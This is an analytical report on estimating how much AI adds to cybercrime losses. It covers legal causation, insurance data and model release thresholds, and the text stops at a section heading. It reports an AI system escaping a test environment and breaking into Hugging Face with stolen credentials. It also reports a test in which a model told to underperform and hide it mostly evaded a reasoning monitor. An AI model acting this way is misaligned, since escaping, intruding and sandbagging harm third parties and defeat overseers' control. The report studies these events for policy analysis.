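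The AI in this account belonged to the victim. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new element and that the other steps didn't need AI. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's report doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own.

How much the AI tool added to the loss depends on what the attackers could have done without it. They already had access to developers' devices, so they might have found another route to the wallets, in which case the tool added little or nothing. If the tool was the only route, the whole loss depended on it. The tool may also have mattered only because it had broad access to Binance's systems. If an ordinary program with the same access would have been just as useful to the attackers, the problem was the access rather than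 the AI model. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reports that Binance is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them. The findings are preliminary, and outside experts have not yet reviewed them.

The size of the loss is clearer, though not final. By November 3, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. If Binance recovers all of it, the theft will have cost about $3.5 billion, plus the cost of the investigation and of suspending deposits and withdrawals. AFP's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026) reports that Binance replaced 98% of the affected assets with its own funds. That shifted the loss from customers to Binance but didn't reduce the total.

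### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on the misuse of its models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attacker behavior and found examples of all 14 types of attack step it lists.

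The study is good evidence of what these attackers wanted from AI. About 69% used it to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% used it to spread through a network they had already entered, so most of the activity was preparation. The AI developer can see somebody write malware in a conversation, but can't see whether the file is later used in 50 attacks or none.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The score adds these parts, whereas the formula for expected loss multiplies its factors, so a person who builds working malware but has no known victims can still get a fairly high score. That makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but nobody can convert the score into dollars. They also say it does not predict whether an attack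 will succeed.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were asking for more dangerous help, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. Better detection alone could produce a rise this large. Suppose 200 medium-risk attackers are active in each half, and Anthropic catches 50 of them in the first and 125 in the second. If it also catches 100 low-risk attackers in each half, the medium-risk share of those caught rises from 33% to 56%.

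The 832 accounts are also a selected group. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail about what the attackers did, and heavy users of a model probably leave more detail than people who ask it for one script.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes fewer cases in more detail. It defines uplift partly as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, which is close to the definition of added damage. But its evidence concerns speed, scale and depth. The hacktivist with the stolen keys, for example, kept a list of 42 targets and got into at least 14. A criminal who stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one company tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. These facts help describe what happened with AI, but the report doesn't estimate what the same people would have done without it.

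Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so we can't infer typical misuse from them. It found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, so these cases are evidence only about weaker ones. Anthropic also sees only the use of Claude. The hacktivist's system compared findings from several AI models, so even in that campaign other developers may hold part of the evidence. An attacker whom Anthropic bans can switch to another company's model or a downloaded one, and any later losses won't appear in Anthropic's data.

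### The "but for" test

When a harm has several causes, courts usually ask whether it would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Estimating added damage involves the same comparison, but a civil court normally has to decide only what is more likely than not, so its answer for each victim is usually all or nothing.

Suppose 100 companies each lose $10 million to attacks that used a model, and each attack had a 60% chance of succeeding without it. On average, the model added $400 million of the $1 billion in losses. But each company probably would have lost its money anyway, so all 100 fail the "but for" test and the developer owes nothing. If the chance without the model were 40%, the model would have added $600 million. Every company would then pass the test, so the developer could owe the full $1 billion if the companies proved the rest of their case.

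The test also gives a strange result when two causes are each enough to do the harm. In the classic example, two fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so under the test neither of the people who started them is responsible. Many American courts therefore ask whether each fire was a "substantial factor" in the harm. English courts sometimes use a similar test of "material contribution", for example when dust from several sources damages a worker's lungs.

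These tests sometimes still require a comparison with a world without the defendant. California courts normally don't treat something as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, though they make an exception for cases like the two fires. SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute", and it is unclear whether the courts would read that phrase the same way.

### Two steps that are both necessary

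Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into a bank's network, and a corrupt employee then approves a $10 million transfer. The theft would have failed if either the model or the employee had been missing.

| What happens | Loss | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the employee both help | $10 million | – |
| Only the employee helps | $0 | $10 million |
| Only the model helps | $0 | $10 million |

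Under the "but for" test, the model and the employee each caused the whole $10 million loss, because stopping either one would have prevented it. Adding the two figures would count the same loss twice. If one report lists the $10 million as caused by AI and another lists it as caused by dishonest employees, the combined loss is still $10 million.

Shapley values, which SaferAI uses to divide an increase among several factors, would assign $5 million each to the model and the employee. But the split depends on how many steps we divide the attack into. If we describe the same theft as ten necessary steps and the model does one of them, its share falls to $1 million, even though removing the model would still prevent the whole loss.

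The loss from the Binance theft is very hard to divide for the same reason. If using the AI tool was one of ten necessary steps, an equal split would assign the tool about $630 million. But the damage it added would be $6.3 billion if nothing could have replaced it, and zero if the attackers had another way in. An equal split may be useful for sharing the cost, but a company deciding whether to remove the tool needs to know how much loss that would prevent.

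### How a court might divide the bill

When courts apportion responsibility, a judge or jury gives each party a percentage of the fault. The percentages reflect how badly each party behaved as well as how much it contributed to the loss, so they don't measure how much damage it added.

Suppose a company loses $50 million in a cyberattack, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the company for ignoring security warnings and 10% to the AI developer. If each party pays only its own share, the developer owes $5 million. But some places have joint liability, which lets a victim collect the other parties' shares from any one of them. The company could then claim $40 million from the developer, and the developer would have to try to recover $35 million of that from the attacker. Foreign criminals rarely pay, so this rule can matter far more to a developer than whether its share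 of the fault is 10% or 15%.

### When another model would have done

Attackers can often choose between several models. Suppose an attack has an expected loss of $6 million with model A, $5 million with model B and $2 million without AI. The attacker uses A but would have used B if A were unavailable, so A added only $1 million to the expected loss. Removing only B would have changed nothing. Removing both models would have reduced the expected loss by $4 million, $3 million of which neither developer could have prevented alone.

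If the two models were equally good, neither would pass the "but for" test. The exception for merging fires doesn't fit well here, because both fires reached the house, whereas model B did nothing in the attack. A court could still hold the developer of the model the attacker used liable, even though a competitor sold something similar. Otherwise, each new competitor would make all the developers safer from lawsuits.

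An AI model can also be essential to the person who makes an attack tool without being essential to the attacks carried out with it. Anthropic's 2025 announcement describes a person who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have made it work without Claude. But the buyers might have attacked the same victims with someone else's ransomware.

Assigning the loss is even harder when nobody knows which model the attacker used. The California Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 1980, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. Women whose mothers had taken DES, a pregnancy drug linked to cancer, couldn't prove which company had made the pills. The court let them claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share.

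That solution would be difficult to apply to AI. The DES pills were essentially identical, but models differ in skill and safeguards, so a model with 40% of ordinary users might have 5% of the criminals, or the reverse. To divide the losses fairly, a court would need to know each model's share of misuse, which can't be calculated for downloaded models because they leave no logs.

### Should developers pay?

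Causation is easiest to establish when a developer's own AI attacks someone without a criminal's involvement. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The responsible model was known, and the break-in wouldn't have happened without it. Fault is still disputed in such cases. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti, who compares developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked and is responsible for what the animal does, even without intending it.

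Legal experts Tucker cites say criminal cases would be harder to win than lawsuits because there is no evidence that the developers designed their models to break into other networks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable but did not plan to sue at the time.

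To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer had a duty of care and caused the loss by breaching it. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may see an AI's unexpected behavior as foreseeable and as evidence of weak safeguards. But Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the possibility that an agent could harm outsiders even if everyone took reasonable care. The victim would then have no negligence claim, even if causation were clear.

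Making a developer pay is harder when a criminal misuses its model, because a court may decide that the crime relieves the developer of responsibility. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that business leaders at a conference in New York disagreed about who should pay for losses from AI attacks. The head of Kraft Heinz wanted developers to take more responsibility. The head of UPS stressed that companies must also protect the data they collect, and a Google representative compared AI developers to computer makers, whose machines criminals also use.

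The comparison with computer makers is weaker if a model does much of the attack itself. A developer can also monitor how customers use a hosted model and cut them off, which a laptop maker normally can't do. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case in which a German court held Google liable for false AI search summaries because it regarded the text as Google's own. Holding a developer liable for code that a criminal requested and then used would go much further.

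CSIS compares AI developers with gun manufacturers, who are generally immune from liability for shootings in the United States but can lose that protection if they knowingly break the rules on sales. By this reasoning, there would need to be clear rules about who may use a powerful model before its developer could be held liable. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want to go further and make both the developers and the users of advanced AI liable for its misuse, which they argue would give companies more reason to prevent attacks. The European Union is extending its rules on defective products to AI, so victims won't have to prove negligence, but InternetUA notes that these rules mainly protect individuals and don't cover losses to businesses.

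Liability could also increase net damage if developers respond by refusing more requests about security and defenders lose more help than attackers do. CSIS reports that prominent researchers already complain that safeguards make public models nearly useless for their work.

A developer that keeps detailed logs and looks for misuse collects evidence that victims of its customers' attacks could use against it, while one that releases a model for anyone to download has no such logs, even if criminals use that model more. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage of not looking for misuse by requiring hosted services to keep records, but this wouldn't provide records of a model running on an attacker's own computer.

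## Do loss statistics show an effect of AI?

Statistics covering thousands of attacks might reveal an effect of AI that investigators can't establish in any single case. Several companies published figures in 2026 that seem to show one. Most measure how often victims think attackers used AI, or how losses changed while AI was improving. To find the damage AI added, we would also need to know what losses would have been without it.

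### IBM's extra million dollars

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that a quarter of the malicious breaches in the company's yearly study were AI-enabled. These cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study, which covers breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026.

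The announcement doesn't define "AI-enabled", but it describes these breaches as mostly deepfake impersonation (fake video or audio of a real person) and AI-enabled malware. Victims can often work out afterwards that a video call was fake, but it is much harder to tell whether AI wrote a piece of malware or a phishing email. So the 25% is closer to the share of breaches where somebody noticed AI than to the share where attackers used it. The figure was about 16% a year earlier, and some of the increase may come from companies looking harder for AI.

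The $1 million gap also understates the difference between breaches with and without AI, because the $4.99 million average includes the AI-enabled breaches. If all the breaches in the study were malicious, the other three quarters would have cost about $4.65 million on average, and the gap would be $1.35 million.

Neither gap measures added damage, because the victims of AI-enabled breaches may differ from other victims. Suppose a breach costs $8 million at a large company and $3.5 million at a small one, whether or not the attacker uses AI. If large companies suffer a third of all breaches but 56% of the AI-enabled ones, the average cost is $5 million for all breaches and about $6 million for AI-enabled ones, even though AI made no breach more expensive.

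IBM's figures suggest that this explains part of the gap. About 62% of the AI-driven attacks targeted critical infrastructure, most often financial services and energy, where breaches cost an average of $6.3 million and $5.2 million. If those two sectors split the 62% evenly and the remaining attacks cost the overall average, we would expect AI-enabled breaches to cost about $5.5 million even if AI had no effect. That would account for nearly half of the $1 million gap, though the even split is a guess.

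Some companies also investigate breaches more thoroughly than others. A bank that hires a forensic team for three months is more likely to find signs of AI, and the team's fees raise the cost of the breach. A small company that just restores its backups will spend less and probably find no evidence of AI.

The gap could also hide a large effect. Suppose existing breaches cost $5 million each, and AI lets criminals attack 500 small businesses they would otherwise have ignored, each of which loses $1 million. AI has then added $500 million of damage, even though the AI-enabled breaches cost less than the others.

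### Where the 84% comes from

Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), a yearly survey of IT and security professionals, reported that criminals had exploited AI in attacks on 84% of surveyed victims. Semperis announced the results on October 14, 2026, and CBS News covered them the same day in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The company sells protection for identity systems, which control who can log in to a network, and the survey also found that 87% of attacks targeted those systems. Semperis has a commercial interest in both results, though that doesn't make them wrong.

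CBS describes the 84% as a share of victims, but Semperis describes it as a share of attacks, and the two can be very different. In the survey, 69% of respondents had been targets more than once in a year. If 100 victims suffered three attacks each, and 84 of them noticed AI in only one, AI would have played a part in 28% of the attacks.

Semperis counts attacks that used AI "in some way", which could include an attack where a criminal only asked a chatbot to correct the grammar in a ransom note. A smaller share, 40%, said they had been victims of an "AI-based" attack, but this may be a percentage of all respondents, including those whose organizations were not attacked. Among ransomware victims, 44% said attackers had exploited the victim's own AI systems, which is different from an attacker getting help from a model.

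Even an accurate 84% would measure how often attackers used AI, not how much damage it added.

Proofpoint, another security company, asked about AI's effect rather than its use. In its survey, 65% of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective (Palmer, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, 2026). The sample was 953 security staff in 12 countries (クラウド Watch, *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面*, 2026). But victims can't observe how the same attack would have gone without AI. Security staff may also prefer to think that an attacker with unusually good tools beat them.

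### The 80% that MIT withdrew

A similar claim had spread a year earlier. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported that attackers used AI in 80.8% of 2,811 ransomware cases, citing research from the business school MIT Sloan. Later in 2025, MIT withdrew the working paper behind the claim after security specialists objected that it didn't show the gangs it named were using AI.

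An analyst can get a percentage as high as 80.8% by classifying gangs instead of attacks, without finding AI in each of the roughly 2,270 attacks it represents. If a gang used AI in 5 of its 300 attacks and the analyst labels it an "AI user", all 300 may count as AI attacks.

TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026) quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which described the same period quite differently: "Hands-on-keyboard intrusions still dominated". Malwarebytes also reported the first confirmed AI-orchestrated attacks. Many of the people at the keyboard may have used AI to write emails or code, so their attacks could count as "AI" in one survey and "human" in another.

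### Complaints and insurance claims

Police and insurers record cybercrime losses whether or not anyone noticed that AI was used. *US cybercrime losses hit $21bn as SMB coverage gap persists* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the FBI's latest total. The insurer Coalition provides claims data in its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), as does its researcher Daniel Woods in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (2026). *The State of Ransomware 2026* (Sophos, 2026) surveys ransomware victims, and *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026) has counts from the insurance broker Marsh.

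| What was measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | 2025 against 2024 | Up 26%, to $21 billion |
| Average cost of a claim at Coalition | 2025 against 2024 | Down 19% |
| Frequency of email-compromise claims at Coalition | Late 2025 | Up 30% |
| Average cost of recovering from ransomware, excluding the ransom (Sophos) | 2026 report against 2025 report | Up 11%, to $1.7 million |
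| Incidents reported by Marsh's clients | Last two weeks of October 2026 against last two weeks of May | Up from 48 to 105 |

The FBI total was already growing by between 21% and 64% a year from 2021 to 2024, and we can't tell from the data how fast it would have grown in 2025 without AI. At 21% growth, losses would have reached about $20.1 billion without AI, so AI would have added roughly $0.8 billion. At 33%, the 2024 rate, they would have reached $22.1 billion, and AI would seem to have prevented more than $1 billion of losses.

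Counting complaints that mention AI misses the cases where the victim didn't notice it. In 2025, business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a company's email account, cost more than seven times as much as ransomware, data breaches and stolen intellectual property combined, according to Insurance Business' *Business email fraud drives bulk of US cybercrime losses* (2026). An accountant who pays a fake invoice can't easily tell whether a person or a model wrote the email.

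Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026), which draws on claims from more than 110,000 policyholders, is more useful because it separates different kinds of attack. Overall claim frequency was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025, but email compromise rose by 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods thinks AI contributed by automating work such as writing phishing messages and searching hacked inboxes. That is plausible, but one of the examples is an AI-enabled phishing service called EvilTokens, which may have helped sustain the increase but appeared in February 2026, after it had started.

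Marsh's count of incidents rose from 48 to 105 in five months. Meredith Schnur, who leads its US and Canadian cyber practice, told Reuters that AI could be blamed for "a significant number" of them. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large jump if the incidents were independent, but they may not be. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes one hacker whose AI agents broke into about 100 companies in the weeks after September 25. A single campaign like that could account for most of Marsh's 57 extra incidents. That would be an effect of AI, but a poor guide to the next year. The two fortnights counted may also differ in how many clients Marsh had, or how willing they were to report minor incidents.

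Japan's largest property insurers also reported a sharp rise in cyber claims in November (Sano, 2026, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers*). But insurers often can't tell which claims involve AI, and most aren't set up to track them. Allianz describes AI losses as "frequently underreported, difficult to quantify or attribute" (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Its AI losses include those from a company's own use of AI, so even a complete count of its AI claims would cover much more than cyberattacks.

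### Forecasts that look like data

Some recent reports about AI and insurance are forecasts, not evidence of losses that have already happened. *AI Cyberattacks Could Raise Insurance Claims* (Underhill, 2026) reports a November warning from Coalition that AI could increase claims and premiums. The research firm GlobalData expects worldwide cyber premiums to grow by 6.9% in 2026, to $16.6 billion, and by 10% in 2027, according to Insurance Journal.

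Premiums are also a poor substitute for losses. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports on an analysis by the rating agency Moody's. Insurers may lower prices to compete for customers, even if they expect more attacks. Total premiums can still rise if more companies buy insurance.

IBM's follow-up survey in May 2026 found that 85% of organizations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI could do. A study of the average cost of a breach would not count that spending.

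### Before and after a release

The simplest way to estimate a model's effect is to compare losses before and after its release. The comparison has to account for the existing trend, since losses that grow by 2% a month will be about 13% higher after six months even if the model has no effect. Analysts usually fit a trend to the earlier months, project it forward and treat the difference between actual and projected losses as the effect.

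The most important confounder is the release of other models. Competing developers now release models within weeks of each other, so an increase in losses after one release could come from any of several models. A shorter measurement period would contain fewer rival releases, but it could miss some of the model's effect, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not file claims until months after a break-in.

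Patching can lower the estimate. Suppose a new model raises losses by 10%, and a software update lowers them by 10% in the same month. The total hardly changes, so the model appears harmless. If companies installed the update because they feared the model, the analyst should count that reduction when calculating the model's net added damage. If they would have installed it anyway, the analyst should remove its effect. Loss data alone can't distinguish these cases because they don't record why companies patched.

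### Exposed and less exposed crimes

Another design, called difference-in-differences, compares a kind of crime where AI should help a lot with one where it should help less:

estimated effect = change in the exposed crime − change in the less exposed crime

Suppose losses from email fraud rise from $100 million to $130 million, while losses from a crime less exposed to AI rise by 5%. Email fraud would have reached $105 million if it had grown at the same rate, so the estimated effect of AI is $25 million. This comparison removes the effect of anything that raises both kinds of loss by the same percentage, such as growth in the number of insured companies. Coalition informally makes the same kind of comparison between email compromise and its other claims.

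The design fails if something other than AI affects only one of the crimes. For ransomware, the biggest danger is probably a change in how many victims pay. Semperis found that the share of organizations that paid a ransom fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Coveware's *Mass Data Exfiltration Campaigns Lose Their Edge in Q4 2025* reports that after several large data thefts, most victims didn't reply to the extortion demand. A legal ban on payments could have a stronger effect. If ransomware losses fell by 20% because fewer victims paid, and email fraud losses didn't change, the formula would give a 20-point effect of AI on email fraud when there was none.

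Payment rates can also distort counts of attacks. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports record ransomware activity, but many such counts rely on websites where gangs name victims who haven't paid. If the payment rate falls from 69% to 59%, the number of unpaid victims per 1,000 attacks rises from 310 to 410, an increase of almost a third without any extra attacks.

Criminals who earn less from ransomware may also switch to email fraud. If 100 crimes move from ransomware to email fraud, the difference between the two counts grows by 200 but the total stays the same. Analysts can check whether the two kinds of crime rose and fell together before AI became useful, but even if they did, they might not have continued to do so without AI.

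The kinds of attack were changing quickly anyway. According to Sophos, the share of ransomware attacks that began with an exploited software flaw fell by 14 percentage points in a year, to 18%. If AI was helping attackers find flaws, that share might have been expected to rise. AI may also now help with every kind of attack, which would leave no unaffected kind for comparison. If AI raises losses from one crime by 30% and from another by 10%, comparing the two shows only the 20-point difference.

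### Matching similar claims

An insurer could also pair each claim that involved AI with one that didn't, choosing victims of the same size, in the same industry and year, with similar security. This would remove much of the problem with IBM's averages, because it would compare a large bank with another large bank.

The main confounder in comparing attacks with and without AI is how thoroughly each company investigated, because a more thorough investigation costs more and is more likely to detect AI use. Excluding investigation costs and comparing only cases with equally detailed investigations would help, but some attacks in the "no AI" group will still have used AI without anyone noticing. If AI adds $1 million to the cost of an attack and half of the "no AI" group used it, the measured difference will be only $500,000.

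Matching can also remove part of the effect we want to measure. If AI lets a gang attack a large manufacturer instead of a small shop, much of the added damage comes from the change of victim. Comparing the manufacturer with another manufacturer leaves that damage out of the estimate. Matching also misses most of the damage from attacks that would never have happened without AI. At best, it measures AI's effect on the loss per successful attack.

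### Why a small increase doesn't show up

According to GovAI's summary of *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a study by Lukosiute and colleagues, the data are "too incomplete and ambiguous for incremental AI-driven increases to be directly detectable" because of underreporting, inconsistent measurements and changing definitions of crime.

Underreporting wouldn't hide a change in losses if the reporting rate stayed constant. If victims always reported 10% of their losses, a 20% increase in real losses would appear as a 20% increase in reported losses. But the reporting rate can change. If it rises from 10% to 12%, reported losses rise by 20% even if real losses stay the same. News about AI attacks could make more victims report.

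Complete reporting would still leave a lot of random variation, because a few large losses make up much of the total. Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 independent claims a year, and the standard deviation of a claim is five times the average claim. The 95% margin of error for the change in average cost from one year to the next is then about 31%. A 12% increase from AI would be lost in the noise, and a 19% fall like Coalition's could happen by chance. The margin for the number of claims is only about 6%, so an increase in attacks is much easier to detect than an increase in dollars per attack. (Policy limits reduce the variation, but they do it by cutting off the largest losses.)

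If AI doubled the number of successful attacks within a year, most of these sources would probably show the increase, though we would still have to work out how much of it AI caused and which models were responsible. But changes in reporting could hide even a 20% increase, which would be about $100 billion a year on GovAI's estimate.

### Better records

Insurers and police could start by recording AI use in more detail than yes or no. A claim form could distinguish confirmed use, suspected use, no sign of AI after an investigation, and no investigation. Currently, an attack that nobody investigated for AI use can easily be counted as one without AI. The form could also name the model, if known, and list ransoms, recovery costs and lost income separately, so that analysts don't mistake a change in the definition of "loss" for a trend.

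An insurer could also choose 400 claims a year at random and investigate them all equally thoroughly. That would estimate the share with detectable AI use to within about 5 percentage points, without overrepresenting companies that can afford better investigators. Using the same methods each year would show whether the share was rising.

Unlike insurers, AI developers have data on how their models are misused. Anthropic gave Verizon some of its data on misuse of Claude for the phone company's 2026 report on data breaches, as Guru and colleagues describe. If developers could securely match banned accounts to insurance claims, researchers could see how much attacks that used a particular model cost the victims. They could then check whether victims lost less to similar attackers who had lost access to the model, although a banned attacker may switch to another one.

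GovAI suggests collecting comparable data in more countries, which would reduce the need to extrapolate from British and American surveys to the whole world. It also proposes watching for AI-written code in malware, discussions of AI on criminal forums and changes in the labor market for fraud. These signs of adoption could appear long before any change in the loss totals, but more adoption doesn't always mean more damage, since a scam gang that replaces half its writers with a model may cut its costs without stealing more.

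## Can a dollar trigger be evaluated before a model is released?

Loss statistics appear months after a model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it. To apply a dollar trigger before release, a developer has to combine test results with forecasts of how people will use the model. The result depends so heavily on these forecasts that two careful analysts could reach opposite decisions from the same tests.

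### What a developer can measure, and what it has to forecast

| Quantity | How the developer gets it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests on hacking tasks and simulated networks | People may later find ways to get more out of the model |
| Cost per successful attack | Price of a test run, divided by the success rate | Prices change, and some criminals use stolen accounts |
| Strength of safeguards | Testers try to get forbidden help | Attackers can keep trying after the tests end |
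| Criminal users | Forecast | How many will use the model, and how often |
| Targets | Forecast | Which victims they will choose, and what each will lose |
| Defenses | Forecast | How quickly companies will fix their software |
| Rival models | Forecast | When a comparable model will arrive, and with what safeguards |

Even the measurements can be too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's Astra model, treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to answer some questions wrong and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. Astra was following instructions, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that decided on its own to do this.

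The forecasts are harder because they depend on what other people do, including people who haven't yet heard of the model.

### How OpenAI reached its "Critical" rating

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber capability, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI first raised the possibility that Astra had reached this level on August 7, 2026, after several days of tests. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule this out, so it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

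On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. OpenAI released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

The rating came from several kinds of test. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

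| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks (solved at least once) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software of the kind that contains or screens programs | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

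Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI ran the other two. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated that score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version, and it used two previously unreported flaws.

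OpenAI's own experts also gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, and ordinary research tools, but no hints. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. An attack on a hardened operating system took less than 12 hours.

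The first of two alternative definitions of Critical requires a model to be able to attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The evidence that Astra meets the "many" and "hardened" conditions is mixed. Irregular's successful attacks were on targets including browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none was fully hardened, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI was probably right to be cautious, but another evaluator could have used the same results to put Astra just below the Critical threshold.

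OpenAI had expected to update its 2025 framework before any model became Critical, but it rated Astra under the existing definition.

### Did a dollar estimate enter the decision?

OpenAI's published cyber assessment doesn't estimate how much damage Astra would add. The closest it comes is the phrase "multibillion-dollar consequences", which describes an intrusion into international financial systems, one of three disaster scenarios. The other two are a self-spreading attack on widely used software and the disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort attackers need for each scenario, but it didn't publish a probability for any of the three.

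OpenAI's test for release was whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the test does involve a dollar amount, but without a probability we can't tell how much risk OpenAI accepted. OpenAI could describe a yearly chance of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 as sufficiently small. If severe harm costs $300 billion, the expected loss would be $3 billion a year in the first case and $3 million in the second.

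The full reasoning is in an internal Safeguards Report, which the framework requires to assess the risk that remains after safeguards. A group of senior staff used it to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't rule out that the full report contains a dollar estimate.

The conditions for release were also about capability and access. Astra refuses harmful cyber requests, and refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Vetted organizations and individuals got access later. OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorized actions, and estimated in August that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

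### A $100 billion test

Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that would add more than $100 billion a year to losses from cybercrime. If those losses would otherwise be $500 billion, the central estimate from Lukosiute and colleagues, a model exceeds the limit if it raises them by more than 20%. But their 90% interval for those losses runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose also that the developer thinks the model would raise losses by between 5% and 60%, which is not unusually wide for the risk models described earlier.

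| Losses without the model | 5% increase | 20% increase | 60% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| $500 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $200 billion | $600 billion |

The highest estimate is 120 times the lowest. A 60% increase stays below the trigger if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, but an 11% increase exceeds it if cybercrime costs $1 trillion.

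The law therefore has to specify an acceptable probability of crossing $100 billion, and the developer has to calculate the probability for its model. The calculation requires an assumption about which values in each range are more likely. The lognormal distribution is a common choice, and it suits quantities that are multiplied together.

If we treat both ranges as 90% intervals, the median added damage is $55 billion, the average is $93 billion, and the chance of exceeding $100 billion is 28%. But the median for existing cybercrime losses is then $316 billion, well below the central estimate. Another analyst might keep the same relative spread but center the distributions on $500 billion and 20%. The median added damage is then $100 billion, the average is $170 billion, and the chance of exceeding $100 billion is 50%.

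| The law forbids release if | Ranges as 90% intervals | Centered on $500 billion and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average added damage is above $100 billion | $93 billion: release | $170 billion: no release |
| The chance of exceeding $100 billion is above 50% | 28%: release | 50%: release, barely |
| The chance of exceeding $100 billion is above 10% | 28%: no release | 50%: no release |

The two analysts have the same test results and nearly the same beliefs about the world, but under the first version of the law they disagree about whether the developer can release the model.

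Better tests of the model would not settle whether it would add more than $100 billion in losses, because existing losses are also uncertain. Even if tests established that the increase would be exactly 20%, it would exceed $100 billion only if existing losses were above $500 billion. Using the 90% intervals, the chance of that is 26%.

A regulator could remove that uncertainty by publishing an official figure for yearly losses. But if that figure is $500 billion, a $100 billion trigger is in effect a 20% increase. This might be a good rule, as long as people understand that it doesn't measure $100 billion in actual damage.

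A limit on the chance of a single $1 billion attack would need a separate calculation.

### What safeguards do to the estimate

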